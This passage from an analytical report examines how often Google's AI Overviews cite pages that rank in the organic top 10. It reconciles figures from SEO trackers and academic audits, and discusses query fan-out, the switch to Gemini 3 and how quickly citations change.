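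The average overview cited three pages from the top 20, down from five in a similar seoClarity analysis in May 2025. The share of overviews whose citations all ranked in the top 10 fell from 19% to 6%. An earlier seoClarity analysis of 432,000 keywords, apparently the May one, found that overviews cited the first-ranked page more than half the time.

These results are better evidence of a change at Google than the two Ahrefs percentages, because seoClarity describes its two analyses as similar and mentions no change in how it collects citations. But the analyses used different numbers of keywords, and seoClarity did not publish the top-10 overlap for May. Some or all of the decline could have come before July.

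Overviews also got much shorter that summer, shrinking from an average of about 5,300 characters in July to 1,600 in August by seoClarity's count. A shorter overview may need fewer sources, which would reduce the number of ranked pages it cites without reducing the overlap. But shorter source lists alone don't explain the fall from 19% to 6%. They should have made complete matches more common, because short lists are the easiest to match completely, and overviews with a single citation had an overlap of 89%.

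The 32% conflicts with other figures in the same post, where 56% of 5.1 million citations come from the top 20 and 73% of those come from the top 10, so 41% of all citations come from the top 10. The figures probably differ because the 5.1 million includes repeated links to the same page. There are 14.1 citations per overview, about 2.5 of them to the three highest-ranked pages. But those pages have a 43%, 37% and 31% chance of being cited, so an overview cites only 1.1 of them on average. Each one cited must therefore have been counted more than twice on average. Counting each page only once could lower the 41% to 32%.

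In the same data, 90% of overviews cited at least one page from the top 10. This measure has caused confusion before. In 2024, Search Engine Land's *Google AI Overviews, organic results overlap jumps to 99%, analysis finds* compared a seoClarity figure of this kind with an earlier analysis of Google's experimental AI answers, in which only 4.5% of links matched a page on the first page of results. The apparent jump came mostly from the change in measure, since the 99% is a share of overviews and the 4.5% is a share of links. An overview with one source from the top 10 and nine from outside it would count toward the 99%, though only 10% of its links overlap.

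### Surfer's old 52% and its newer data

Surfer, which sells software for optimizing web pages, reports that 52% of the sources in 405,576 overviews ranked in the top 10 (Caci, *Google AI Overviews Study*). Surfer updated that post on 17 September 2026, published the same study on its new website the next day (Caci, 2026, *AI Overviews Study*), and updated the new version in November. These dates make the figure look more recent than it is.

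The data are almost certainly from 2024, before both Ahrefs studies. The text gives no collection date, but it compares results when Search Labs, Google's program for testing experimental features, is turned on and off. It also mentions page tags beginning with "SGE", for Search Generative Experience, the earlier name of AI Overviews. More decisively, *Everything We Know So Far About AI Overviews* (Monahan, 2025), a review from 30 June 2025, lists the same 52% among the findings of May to December 2024.

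Surfer's newer research is more useful here because it covers both the full set of citations and the visible ones in the same overviews. Hardwick (2025), in *67.82% of AIO Citations Don’t Rank In Google's Top 10*, studied 10,000 keywords, 76% of which had an AI Overview. To approximate Google's query fan-out, he used Gemini to generate related searches for each keyword, then collected the top 10 results for the original query and the related searches. Only 32.2% of all cited pages ranked in any of these lists. Among the three citations visible without clicking "Show all", the share was 54.1%.

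Hardwick's headline measure is more generous than top-10 overlap, since it counts pages that rank only for a related search. He gave the split in a second post, Hardwick, in *Ranking for Multiple Fan-Out Queries Dramatically Increases Your Chances of Getting Cited*. Of the cited pages that ranked at all, 51.2% ranked for both the original query and a related search, and another 19.6% for the original query only. The ordinary top-10 overlap was therefore

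32.2% × (51.2% + 19.6%) = 22.8%

In Surfer's data, counting all citations instead of only the three visible ones cut the share from 54.1% to 32.2%, or by about 40%. The same proportional cut would take Ahrefs' 76% down to 45%, leaving only seven percentage points of the fall to 38% to be explained by changes at Google.

That correction is probably too large. Surfer's shares include related searches, and Surfer seems to have counted every citation in each overview, whereas Ahrefs recorded only 4.6 per overview in March. Counting fewer citations should lower the share less. The earlier guess of 55% for a comparable July figure allows for this, and it looks reasonable or even a little high given Surfer's data.

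Surfer and other trackers may also define a citation differently. According to Hardwick, google.com and youtube.com together supply about 40% of AI Overview citations. In February 2026 data from the tracker SE Ranking, YouTube leads with 10.7%, and google.com is not among the ten most cited websites. If Surfer counted links to Google's own pages and SE Ranking did not, that alone would lower Surfer's overlap, because such pages seldom appear as organic results.

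### SE Ranking and the switch to Gemini 3

Google made Gemini 3 the default model for AI Overviews on 27 January 2026. On 5 January, SE Ranking had collected results for 100,000 keywords in the United States, 5,000 in each of 20 subject areas. It repeated the collection on 29 January and in February. It counted only the sources in the panel to the right of the overview, not links inside the text.

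Both the switch to Gemini 3 and a bug affected the late January data. *Gemini 3 and a Google bug left 1 in 10 AI Overviews* (Khromova, 2026) reports that 10.63% of overviews had no sources, compared with 0.11% before the switch. Google told users that the missing sources were a bug. *Gemini 3 impact on AI Overviews* (Deda, 2026) puts the share at 1.27% after the fix. Deda dates the fix to early February but also says the bug lasted two to three weeks, which would put its end closer to mid-February. Khromova still treated it as unresolved on 11 February.

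The missing lists alone would not have changed Ahrefs' percentage, because an overview without citations adds nothing to a pooled overlap. But the remaining lists were also unusual. The share with only one to five sources rose from 6% to 13%, and lists of 16 to 25 sources also became more common. Any data Ahrefs collected in those weeks would not represent normal behavior well.

The bug also reversed one of SE Ranking's conclusions. Khromova found that the number of different websites cited had dropped by 14%, but Deda found in the February data that it had risen by 9.3% since early January, from 89,262 to 97,574.

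Still, 42.4% of the websites cited on 5 January had no citations in February, and 46,182 newly cited websites had appeared. Nearly all of this turnover was among rarely cited websites. Only one of the 500 most cited dropped out, and no newly cited website entered that group.

The 42.4% therefore exaggerates how much change an ordinary reader would notice. The January overviews had roughly 700,000 citations. If the 37,870 lost websites had two citations each, they accounted for about 11% of the total, and if they had one each, about 5%. SE Ranking did not publish how many citations each lost website had, but only about half of the websites with one or two citations were still cited during the bug.

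It is also unclear how much of the turnover Gemini 3 caused. Linehan found ordinary turnover in late 2025, so a website cited only once in January could easily vanish by February without a new model. SE Ranking had collected the same kind of data on 10 November and 13 December and could have measured turnover in a period without a switch, but neither post gives that comparison.

The case that the switch lengthened the source lists is stronger. The average overview had 11.55 sources on 5 January and 15.22 in February, an increase of 31.8%. The average rose in all 20 subject areas, by between 6% (insurance) and 76% (sports and exercise). In May 2026, however, Seer Interactive found an average of 11.4 sources, and only about a tenth of its overviews had more than 16, so the February level may not be typical of other keywords or may not have lasted.

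Deda reported a top-10 overlap of 19% in February 2026. The overlap was 20% or less for over 60% of queries and above 40% for only 4.2%. But neither SE Ranking post includes an overlap from before the switch to Gemini 3, so it is unclear whether the switch lowered the overlap.

Longer source lists alone would have lowered the percentage somewhat. An overlap of 19% among an average of 15.22 sources is about 2.9 top-10 pages per overview. The same number of pages among January's 11.55 sources would be an overlap of 25%. The same growth in sources would lower Ahrefs' 76% to 58%. To halve the percentage, Google would also have had to cite fewer top-10 pages, or add many more sources than SE Ranking observed.

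### Longer lists and stable numbers of ranked pages

A similar calculation helps to reconcile some of the trackers' results. Surfer's 2024 overviews had about five sources and an overlap of 52%, or 2.6 top-10 pages each. SE Ranking's had 2.9 each in February 2026. The number of top-10 pages per overview hardly differed between the two studies, but the percentage fell by almost two thirds because SE Ranking's overviews had three times as many sources.

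This fits the Ahrefs data, in which the recorded number of top-10 pages per overview also rose slightly while the percentage halved. It does not fit seoClarity's finding that the average number of top-20 pages fell from five to three between May and October 2025. The companies used different keywords, and two studies can agree by chance. Still, much of the long-term decline in overlap probably comes from Google adding sources, and a smaller part from Google dropping ranked pages.

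Differences between companies are less reliable than changes within one company's data. Pagadala (2026), in *User First Intelligence*, compared two commercial platforms' estimates of monthly visits to the same new section of a telecommunications website. The estimates differed by a factor of 7.5 to 27, but the platforms agreed on which of two sections of the website was larger in 60 of 66 pairs. Trackers can read citations directly from a results page, which makes them easier to measure than visits, so the overlap figures should differ less. But they still depend on each company's keywords and software.

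The only overlap figures from after the switch are SE Ranking's 19% and possibly Ahrefs' undated 38%. The table lists the trackers' results in date order, using the publication date where a company gave no collection date.

| Tracker | Date | Figure | Unit counted | Sample |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Surfer (Caci) | Probably 2024 | 52% | Sources in the organic top 10 | 405,576 overviews for English queries |
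| BrightEdge | February–July 2025 | 16.1–16.9% | Sources in the organic top 10 | Its tracked keywords, number not given |
| Ahrefs | Published July 2025 | 76% | Up to three most visible citations, in the top 10 | 1.9 million citations from 1 million overviews |
| BrightEdge | September 2025 | 54.5% | Citations ranking anywhere in organic results | Keywords in nine industries, number not given |
| seoClarity | 12 October 2025 | 32% (41% from its pooled citations) | Citations in the organic top 10 | 362,000 US desktop queries |
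| seoClarity | 12 October 2025 | 90% | Overviews citing at least one top-10 page | Same queries |
| Surfer (Hardwick) | Published November 2025 | 54% | Three visible citations, in the top 10 for the query or a related search | About 7,600 overviews |
| Surfer (Hardwick) | Published December 2025 | 23% (calculated) | All citations, in the top 10 for the query itself | Same overviews |
| SE Ranking (Deda) | February 2026 | 19% | Sources in the right-hand panel, in the top 10 | 100,000 US keywords, about 60% with an overview |
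| Ahrefs | Published March 2026 | 38% | All recorded citations, in the first ten blocks of any kind | 4 million citations from 863,000 results pages |

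## What academic audits found

University researchers had already found little overlap between AI Overview citations and search rankings before Google switched to Gemini 3 in January 2026. Unlike Ahrefs, they reported where their queries came from and when they ran them. They also tried to record every citation.

### Low overlap before Gemini 3

The earliest of these audits, *Characterizing Web Search in the Age of Generative AI* by Kirsten, Grosse Perdekamp and colleagues, dates from September 2025, two months after Ahrefs published its 76% figure. The researchers ran 4,706 queries on Google. The largest groups were 1,750 questions that people had typed into ChatGPT and 1,000 Bing searches. The rest covered politics, executive orders, science, products and 100 trending topics. For each query, the researchers requested the AI Overview and up to 100 organic results together, from a logged-out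 machine in the United States. They repeated the searches from Germany and found only minor differences.

On average, 53% of the domains an overview cited were outside the organic top 10, and 27% were outside the top 100. For exact pages, the overlap was below 50% with the top 10 and below 60% with the top 100. Kirsten and colleagues also report that overlap is higher for domains than for pages, so the page overlap with the top 10 was presumably below the 47% for domains.

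The top-100 figures are less reliable than the top-10 ones because Google was removing the option to load 100 results that month. The researchers give an exact date, 15 September, only for the trending queries.

Grossman and colleagues collected their data on 7 and 8 December 2025, seven weeks before the switch to Gemini 3. Their 11,500 queries included the 5,000 representative ones, along with shopping keywords, debate questions, factual questions and "near me" searches. They compared sources for the 7,439 queries where the organic results, the overview and Google's Gemini chatbot each returned at least one source. The average Jaccard similarity between the cited pages and the first page of organic results was 0.18.

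To compare this with the trackers' percentages, one has to convert it. If *a* is the number of cited pages, *r* the number of ranked pages and *s* the number of pages in both lists, rearranging the formula for Jaccard similarity gives

s = J(a + r) / (1 + J)

The averages were 9.24 cited pages and 8.75 ranked pages, 17.99 in all, so

s = 0.18 × 17.99 / 1.18 ≈ 2.7

An average overview thus shared about 2.7 pages with the first page of results, which is 2.7/9.24, or about 30% of its citations.

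This is an approximation and probably a little too high, because it applies averages to a formula meant for single queries. If both lists always had the same length, and half of the queries had a similarity of 0 and the other half 0.36, the average similarity would still be 0.18, but the average share of citations in both lists would be 26%, not 30%. In the other direction, a first page with 8.75 results lowers the overlap because it is slightly shorter than a full top 10.

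The same conversion gives very different percentages for different kinds of query. The last column is only a rough guide, because it is calculated as if the lists had the same average lengths in every group.

| Kind of query | Jaccard similarity | Approximate share of citations on the first page |
|---|---|---|
| Debate questions | 0.24 | 38% |
| Complex questions from Reddit | 0.21 | 34% |
| Factual questions | 0.19 | 31% |
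| Representative queries | 0.17 | 28% |
| Local searches | 0.14 | 24% |
| Product questions | 0.12 | 21% |
| Product keywords | 0.08 | 14% |

A tracker that checks mostly shopping terms would therefore report less than half the overlap of one that checks debate questions, even on the same day and with the same counting rules. This difference in search terms alone could explain much of the disagreement between the commercial trackers in 2025.

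The rank-biased overlap between citations and organic results was 0.31 in a smaller sample that simulated desktop searches, compared with 0.23 in the main collection, which simulated phone searches. The 30% figure may therefore be somewhat low for desktop searches, which seoClarity used for its 32%.

Citations and rankings can be related even when their overlap is low. Grossman and colleagues also compared Google's organic results with Bing's for 100 queries and found a rank-biased overlap of only 0.14, so Google's overviews are closer to Google's own rankings than Bing's rankings are.

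### Websites instead of pages

The audit by Xu and colleagues seems at first to contradict these results. They submitted 55,393 trending queries between 13 March and 21 April 2026, after the switch to Gemini 3, and got 7,583 overviews averaging 8.1 citations each. They found that 70.2% of the cited domains also appeared on the first page of search results.

The figure looks so high partly because it is based on domains instead of pages. But Kirsten and colleagues also counted domains and found only 47% in the top 10, so most of the difference must have another cause.

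The more important reason is that Xu and colleagues compared the citations with every link on the first page, about 32 on average. Their results for shorter lists show how much the number of links matters.

| First-page links included | Cited domains that match |
|---|---|
| First 5 | 31.5% |
| First 10 | 48.0% |
| All, about 32 | 70.2% |

Half of the first-page links led to platforms such as YouTube, Facebook, Instagram and Reddit, so citations to those platforms could very easily match a domain on the first page. The published totals imply that 93% of those citations did, compared with 68% of citations to all other websites. But the platforms supplied only 14% of all citations, so leaving them out would lower the overall match rate by just a few percentage points.

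The first-ten figure of 48% is very close to the 47% from September 2025. The measures differ slightly, since the first ten links on a page can include videos and social media posts as well as organic results. The queries also differ, with sports making up half of the trending sample. Still, if Gemini 3 had made Google stop citing websites in the top 10, there would probably be a clear gap between the two audits.

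*Measuring AI Search Visibility for AEO and GEO* (Mehri, Mehrbod and colleagues, 2026) reports that more than half of the websites cited in AI Overviews were outside the organic top 10 for its set of searches without brand names. Its four authors founded Elementera, which sells measurements of this kind. The paper does not give the exact percentage, but a domain overlap below 50% is consistent with both academic audits.

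Some published overlaps are higher still because they ignore individual queries. For *Answer Bubbles*, Huang, Goyal and colleagues (2026) ran 11,000 real searches on Google and found that AI Overviews and organic results shared 68% of their 100 most common domains. They pooled the sources from all the queries before comparing them, so a domain that is common in both pools counts as shared however much its frequencies differ. Reddit, for example, appeared in the organic results for 42% of queries and in overviews for 7%. Two systems could have a pooled overlap of 100% without citing the same website for the same query. The 68% is therefore weak evidence about whether ranking for a query helps a website get cited for it.

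### Before and after the model switch

The newest audit counted exact pages and took place well after the switch. In *Does the Citation Matter?* (2026), Agnoli, Barna and colleagues submitted 3,611 health questions to Google between 16 and 18 September 2026. The questions came from HealthBench, OpenAI's test of how well AI systems handle health conversations, so they were much longer than typical searches (median 31 words). Google showed an overview for 96.4% of them.

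Agnoli and colleagues compared the overviews with only the first five organic results, because earlier research suggests that users rarely read further. They found that Google had cited 44.4% of those results. Ahrefs measured the reverse, the share of cited pages that rank in the top 10. A similar share for the top five can be calculated from the paper's totals. Of the 23,657 cited pages that the researchers' software could read, 6,412 were in the top five, or 27%. If none of the unreadable citations were in the top five, the share would be about 24%.

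The top-10 overlap for these questions must be at least 27%, since the top ten includes the top five, and it was probably well above that because pages ranked sixth to tenth get some citations too. That would be no lower than the December 2025 estimate of 30%, although Google may rely more on highly ranked pages for health questions than for other topics.

| Audit | Collected | Queries | Citations per overview | Share of citations that match |
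|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kirsten and colleagues | September 2025 | 4,706 | 9 (median) | 47% of domains, organic top 10 |
| Grossman and colleagues | 7–8 December 2025 | 11,500 | 9.24 | About 30% of pages, first page of organic results (converted) |
| Xu and colleagues | 13 March–21 April 2026 | 55,393 | 8.1 | 48% of domains, first ten links |
| Agnoli and colleagues | 16–18 September 2026 | 3,611 | 8.5, if any | 27% of readable pages, organic top five |

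The September and December 2025 audits are the most relevant to the Ahrefs figures. They counted all citations and found that fewer than half of the cited pages were in the top 10 in September, and about 30% were on the first page in December. Gemini 3 cannot have caused either result, because it arrived later. If 76% of all cited pages had been in the top 10 in July, that share would have had to fall by about 30 percentage points within roughly two months and then keep falling. It is much more likely that a full count in July would also have been far below 76%. BrightEdge's figure of about 16% for that month supports this.

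The audits from 2026 don't show a further collapse after the switch, but they can't rule out a smaller decline, because no one has published the same measure for the same queries before and after January 2026. Grossman and colleagues released their queries and the web addresses Google returned, so someone could repeat their audit.

The number of citations per overview was also fairly steady, averaging between eight and just over nine in all four audits. Huang and colleagues found a slightly lower average of 7.0. None of these studies found the jump that SE Ranking reported in early 2026. All five academic figures are well above the 4.6 citations per page in Ahrefs' March data, which strengthens the case that Ahrefs' software was still missing many citations.

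The number of citations varied widely around these averages. In September 2025, a tenth of the queries with an overview had at most one citation, and another tenth had 17 or more. According to Kirsten and colleagues, the overviews with more than 30 sources mostly answered open-ended questions, such as which jobs AI agents will replace. Overviews for short factual questions often had two sources or fewer. About 9% of the overviews for health questions had no sources, and this was more common for long questions. Overviews without sources don't count toward a pooled overlap, so it describes only the answers for which Google showed sources.

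### How quickly the citations change

Google often cites different pages in AI Overviews when someone repeats a search. Grossman and colleagues ran 100 queries twice at the same moment, with the same device and location. The Jaccard similarity between the two sets of citations was 0.66, compared with 0.78 for organic results. Changing the city made little difference, but changing the device lowered the similarity to 0.55 for AI Overviews and 0.69 for organic results.

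Small changes in wording also had a large effect on citations. The rank-biased overlap between citations fell from 0.69 for two runs of the same query to 0.49 after edits such as replacing "what is" with "what's". For organic results, it fell less, from 0.86 to 0.74.

The gap in stability between AI Overviews and organic results widens over longer periods. Kirsten and colleagues ran their queries in July and August 2025 and again in September. They report that 18% of pages were in common for AI Overviews and 45% for organic search. Both figures are Jaccard similarities, which understate the share of pages that reappeared. If the two lists are the same length, that share is 2J/(1 + J), or about 30% for AI Overviews and 62% for organic search.

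Some of that turnover may have come from a change in how Google built overviews in summer 2025. According to seoClarity, overviews became much shorter between July and August, and Kirsten and colleagues saw the average number of links fall from 8.4 to 7.2 between their runs. If so, turnover between two ordinary months would be lower.

Mehri and colleagues ran 100 queries three times a day on six days in July 2026 and report that two runs on the same day agreed on 66% of cited pages. That percentage is the share of one list that reappears in the other. It is equivalent to a Jaccard similarity of about 0.50, which is lower than Grossman and colleagues' Jaccard similarity of 0.66.

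| Time between runs | Share of citations that reappear | Source |
|---|---|---|
| None | 80% (converted) | Grossman and colleagues |
| Same day | 66% | Mehri and colleagues |
| Eight days | 48% | Mehri and colleagues |
| About two months | 30% (converted) | Kirsten and colleagues |

The eight-day figure comes from a single pair of days, and the first day differed from all the others in the study. Mehri and colleagues therefore prefer a range of 44% to 56%. The rows also come from different queries, so they don't form a proper curve. But they suggest that a good part of the turnover is immediate and random and the rest builds up over weeks.

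If a page disappears from one day to the next, Google may have stopped using it for that query, or may still be using it but not have shown it in that run. Telling these apart requires at least two runs on the same day. For example, Google might always use a page and show it in 60% of runs, or it might set the page aside on a random 20% of days and show it in 75% of runs on the others. The chance of seeing the page in any one run is 60% in both cases, since 0.8 × 0.75 is 0.6. With one run a day, the two cases therefore look the same however long the tracking lasts. With two runs a day, a page that appears in the first run has a 60% chance of appearing in the second if Google always uses it, and a 75% chance if Google sets it aside on some days.

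Mehri and colleagues applied this kind of correction to another set of overviews. Between one round of collection and the next, 45.7% of cited websites disappeared, but the researchers estimate that Google had stopped using only about 4.5%. They have not finished checking the model behind this estimate, so the exact number could change. Ahrefs' earlier finding that 45.5% of citations changed between checks probably includes a lot of random variation too. Linehan based it on 43,000 keywords, each with at least 16 overviews recorded over a month, but without repeated checks on the same day, this sample cannot separate random variation from real changes in what Google cites.

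Ahrefs' study from October 2026 is consistent with these findings. Makosiewicz and Guan tracked about 37,500 citations in five AI tools every day for 20 days. Between 50% and 83% were gone the next day, but about three quarters of those came back within the 20 days. Citations that had lasted at least eight days before dropping out returned in 96–99% of cases, while 34–41% of one-day citations never returned. These ranges cover all five tools, so they are not rates for AI Overviews specifically.

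Mehri and colleagues found a similar divide for AI Overviews alone. Pages that Google cited on each of the first three collection days had an 82% chance of appearing on the last day, compared with 15% for pages cited on only one of the three. An overview thus seems to have a core of regular sources, along with others that appear only some of the time.

SISTRIX's *AI Citation drift* describes much more stable citations. The German tracker took weekly snapshots from 17 December 2025 to 8 April 2026 and reports that only 5% of the domains in AI Overviews were new each week. For 53% of queries, the cited domains stayed the same for all 17 weeks, although Google usually rewrote the text.

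The low average turnover that SISTRIX reports is hard to believe. The study period includes the switch to Gemini 3 and the bug that left about a tenth of SE Ranking's overviews without sources. Counting domains instead of pages does not explain the difference, because Mehri and colleagues found that even two runs on the same day agreed on only 69% of domains. SISTRIX's figures also don't quite fit together, since the 19% of queries with a weekly turnover of 46% would alone bring the average to almost 9%. Google may reuse stored source lists for some searches, which would make part of SISTRIX's sample look unusually stable.

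### Why the overlap can stay constant

The overlap with rankings can stay the same despite high turnover, because new citations can come from the top 10 as often as the ones they replace. Suppose Google has 30 suitable pages for a query, nine of which rank in the top 10, and each overview cites ten of the 30 at random. Two overviews would share only 3.3 pages on average. But each would cite three top-10 pages on average, so the overlap would stay at 30%. BrightEdge's series for early 2025 moved by less than one percentage point in six months, as one would expect from such a process.

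Random variation makes a single overview an unreliable measure of overlap with the top 10. If each of nine citations had an independent 30% chance of being in the top 10, about one overview in 25 would have none there, and one in ten would have five or more. Someone who checked a query on two days could see the overlap jump from 0% to 56% even if Google had changed nothing.

A website owner who wants to know whether Google cites a page has to repeat the query many times and report how often the page appears. Mehri and colleagues calculate that a page missing from three runs in a row could still appear in up to 63% of runs, at the usual 95% confidence level. After a single run without the page, the upper limit is 95%.

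In a sample of thousands of queries, these random differences largely cancel out. Under the same assumptions, a single overview's overlap would typically differ from the average by about 15 percentage points, but the average of 7,439 overviews would be off by only about 0.2 points. Random turnover cannot explain the difference between 76% and 38% in samples of this size.

Sampling more queries doesn't protect against events that affect all queries at once, such as a bug or a new model. Mehri and colleagues simulated this problem with error margins that accounted for differences between queries but not between days. Margins that should have contained the true value 95% of the time did so in 76% of trials with 25 queries and only 16% with 1,600, because the extra queries narrowed the margins without making the sampled days more typical. An audit from two days in December can therefore be very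 precise about those days and still miss the winter average. The data Xu and colleagues collected over 40 days are safer, as a tracker's data would be if they covered several months and included dates.

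## How Google chooses the pages it cites

Google can cite a page that does not rank for the user's query because its systems look beyond the results for that query. Google's *Attribution and Factuality in Search Generative AI Features*, a November 2026 document for website owners, describes the steps in this process but gives no numbers for them, so outsiders have to infer how much each step contributes to the citations.

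### From search results to displayed links

*Google Explains How Links Are Selected & Shown In AI Overviews & AI Mode* (Schwartz, 2026) reproduces Google's account of the steps. Google starts with an ordinary search for the user's query, checks that the ranked results are relevant and gives snippets from them to its Gemini model. The model may then run related searches, which is called query fan-out. It writes the answer from the pages these searches return, which is called grounding, and links to pages that support the answer. Google's systems then choose which of these links to display.

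| Step | What Google has stated | What outsiders have to infer |
|---|---|---|
| Ranked results | Snippets from relevant results form the basis of the overview | How far down the list Google looks |
| Related searches | The model may run one or more | How often it does so, and how many it runs |
| Supporting links | The links lead to pages that support the answer | Whether the model drew on a page or only found that it agreed |
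| Display | Google balances relevance, quality, layout and diversity | How much each of these counts |

The first step favors pages that rank for the query itself, since the overview starts from them. This fits Ahrefs' March data, in which a page in the top 10 was about 13 times as likely to be cited as one ranked lower in the top 100. But about a third of the citations in the same data were to pages outside the top 100. Google is unlikely to check results that far down for every query, so it probably added most of those pages at a later step.

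Cited pages that rank outside the top 10 could have come from a related search, or Google could have found them while the model was writing. In its 2025 documentation, Google wrote that its models identify more supporting pages "while responses are being generated". A reader of the overview cannot tell whether a cited page influenced the text or only contains the same information.

The display step could lower the overlap even without fan-out. If the first five results all give the same advice, Google might show two of them and use the remaining places for pages that add something different. Layout may also be why Grossman and colleagues got different citations on phone and desktop, because Google says it takes both screen sizes into account.

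A page's structure may matter too. Southern (2026) reported in *AI-Cited Pages More Often Got Straight To The Answer* that pages cited by AI answered a question in their first lines more often than other pages did. The gap was smaller between cited pages and pages that the AI had retrieved but not cited. Direct answers may therefore help partly by making a page more likely to be retrieved.

Search Engine Journal covered a podcast in which Nikola Todorovic, a director at Google Search, explained that fan-out splits a complex query into parallel sub-queries, retrieves results for each and combines them into one answer. Search Engine Journal goes further than Google has and infers that Google runs "an entirely separate retrieval layer" for its AI features. This seems to conflict with Google's guide to generative search, which says that Google relies on its core ranking systems to retrieve pages.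 If fan-out uses those systems, a page cited through it ranks well for a sub-query that the user never typed.

### A page that ranks 45th for the query

The same guide gives an example of fan-out. For the query "how to fix a lawn that's full of weeds", Google lists three possible related searches, on the best herbicides, chemical-free ways to get rid of weeds, and prevention. The table adds four invented pages and their ranks to Google's example.

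| Page (invented) | User's query | Best herbicides | Without chemicals | Prevention |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| University lawn guide | 1 | 14 | 9 | 3 |
| Herbicide comparison | 8 | 1 | Outside top 100 | 52 |
| Blog post on pulling weeds by hand | 45 | Outside top 100 | 2 | 30 |
| Guide to mowing and reseeding | 23 | Outside top 100 | 19 | 1 |

The blog post ranks 45th for the user's query because it covers only one way to deal with weeds. It is one of the best pages for someone who wants to avoid chemicals, and it ranks second for that search. The post is a natural page to cite when Gemini writes a sentence about pulling weeds by hand.

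If the overview cites all four pages, a tracker that checks only the user's query finds two of them in the top 10, an overlap of 50%. But all four rank in the top three for at least one of the four searches. The 50% figure is accurate, but it would be wrong to conclude from it that Google ignored its own rankings when it cited the other two pages.

### Whether wider fan-out explains the low overlap

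In March 2026 Linehan suggested that fan-out had started to play a bigger role, perhaps because of Gemini 3. Seer Interactive's *Initial Research*, published the week Google announced Gemini 3, found that the model ran more searches than Gemini 2.5. Nick Haigler, who leads the agency's AI research, submitted 501 prompts and counted the searches Gemini ran. Gemini 3 averaged 10.7 per prompt, with a range from 3 to 28, up 78% from Gemini 2.5's average of 6.01.

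Haigler measured this in the Gemini model, not in AI Overviews. The prompts went through Google's programming interface (API), with a setting that forced the model to search every time. Many were more demanding than a typical search, such as one asking for the top SEO services for large enterprises. AI Overviews use a customized model, which Google says "may" run "one or more" related searches. A short query could therefore lead to far fewer than ten related searches, or none.

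Even if Seer's averages did apply to AI Overviews, the increase would have had a small effect on the overlap. Suppose that each search, including the one for the user's query, supplies the same number of citations. Let *n* be the number of related searches, and *q* the share of their citations that also rank in the top 10 for the user's query. If all the citations from the user's query rank in its top 10, then

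overlap = (1 + *nq*) / (1 + *n*)

| *q* | Overlap with 6.01 related searches | Overlap with 10.7 related searches |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 14% | 9% |
| 20% | 31% | 27% |
| 50% | 57% | 54% |
| 72% | 76% | 74% |

When Google runs six related searches alongside the user's query, that query already supplies only one citation in seven, so adding more searches changes little. The increase in searches in Seer's data would lower the overlap from 76% by two percentage points. Fan-out can make the overlap low, but this increase could not have halved it.

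The searches may not all count equally. With *q* at 20%, the overlap would fall from 76% to 38% if the share of citations that Google takes from the user's own query dropped from 70% to less than a quarter. That would be a large change in how Google uses fan-out, but counting searches could not detect it.

Fan-out also predates Gemini 3. Google's *AI Overviews and the AI Mode experiment in Search* (March 2025) mentions the technique only for AI Mode and describes overviews as "backed up by top web results". Google's documentation from later in 2025 mentions it for both features. Ahrefs' July 2025 sample may well include overviews that used fan-out. If so, fan-out could have lowered the overlap afterwards only if Google used it more.

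Ahrefs tested the fan-out theory in July 2025 and found the reverse of what it expected. Sub-queries tend to be long and varied, so Ahrefs expected low-ranked pages cited because of fan-out to appear in search for more keywords, and longer ones. It compared cited pages that ranked 11–100 with cited pages in the top 10. The lower-ranked pages appeared for an average of 887 keywords, compared with 1,020 for the top-10 pages, and their keywords averaged 5.2 words, compared with 5.4. Ahrefs suggested that freshness, users' preferences and even their past prompts might play a part in which pages are cited.

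This is evidence against one version of the theory, in which Google cites lower-ranked pages because they are broad and match many sub-queries. But a page needs to rank well for only one sub-query to be picked. The post on pulling weeds by hand would probably appear for few keywords, yet fan-out should bring in pages like it.

The comparison is also biased because a page in the top 10 for one query often belongs to a strong website and ranks for many other queries, with or without fan-out. Comparing cited pages ranked 11–100 with uncited pages in the same range would have avoided this problem. The test also left out the 14.4% of citations that went to pages outside the top 100, where fan-out should matter most.

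Ahrefs' keyword data may not include the relevant searches. Haigler found that 95% of the queries Gemini generated had no recorded search volume. One 17-word query compared four named brands of composite deck boards. A database built mainly from what people type would miss most such queries, so a page could rank first for several without its keyword count rising.

A more direct test is to check whether the cited pages rank for the related searches. In Surfer's data from late 2025, adding related searches to the original query raised the share of cited pages with a top-10 rank from 22.8% to 32.2%. Fan-out could therefore account for about an eighth of the cited pages that did not rank in the top 10 for the original query (9.4 of 77.2 percentage points).

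Fan-out's real contribution is probably larger, because Surfer had to guess which searches Google ran and looked only at the first ten results for each. But even if it were three times as large, it would explain less than 40% of the missing citations. Fan-out probably explains part of the low overlap, but there is little evidence that an increase in fan-out caused the fall from 76% to 38%.

### Videos, forum threads and other routes

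In Ahrefs' March data, at least 5.7% of citations go to pages that Google shows for the query only in a result feature, such as the video pack. When Google cites one of these videos, it isn't clear whether it takes the citation from the video pack or whether the same video suits both the pack and the AI Overview.

Google says that its AI features can include images, videos, product listings and information about local businesses. In its guide, Google encourages website owners to provide this material. Businesses can supply product listings and business details directly through Merchant Center and Google Business Profiles. The answers can also show what people say about products in blogs, videos and forum discussions.

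Ong (2026) reports in *The 50 Most-Cited Websites in Google AI Overviews (November 2026)* that YouTube is still the most cited website in AI Overviews. YouTube received 24.5% of the US citations that went to the top 50 websites, followed by Reddit with 18.1% and Facebook with 12.4%. Ahrefs found more than 1.2 million different YouTube pages among the citations.

The 24.5% is YouTube's share of citations to the top 50 websites only, although Ong also describes it simply as a share of citations. If the top 50 received a hypothetical 40% of all citations, YouTube's share of the total would be 0.245 × 40%, or about 10%, close to the 10.7% SE Ranking found in February. The 24.5% is also not comparable with the 5.6% from March, which covered only YouTube pages outside the top 100.

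Reddit was the most common first citation in Seer Interactive's May 2026 sample of AI Overviews, with 20.4% of first places. Fourteen large publishers, including Forbes, Investopedia and CNET, together had 1.94%. YouTube led in do-it-yourself topics, with 32%. Huang and colleagues found Reddit cited anywhere in only 7% of overviews. The two samples had different queries, but a gap this wide is a reason to be careful with any single figure for Reddit.

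These shares don't measure how many citations lack an organic rank, because Reddit threads and YouTube videos often appear in the organic results too. To count those citations, a tracker would have to check each cited video or thread against the organic results for its query, as Ahrefs did for YouTube in March.

### What Google says about the gap

Google has explained in general terms why the links in an overview can differ from the ordinary results. In a talk covered by Search Engine Journal's *Google Search Central Live NYC*, Danny Sullivan, Google's public liaison for search, attributed the differences to how predictive summaries, grounding links and fan-out work together. His explanation fits the steps in the November document but does not address any particular percentage.

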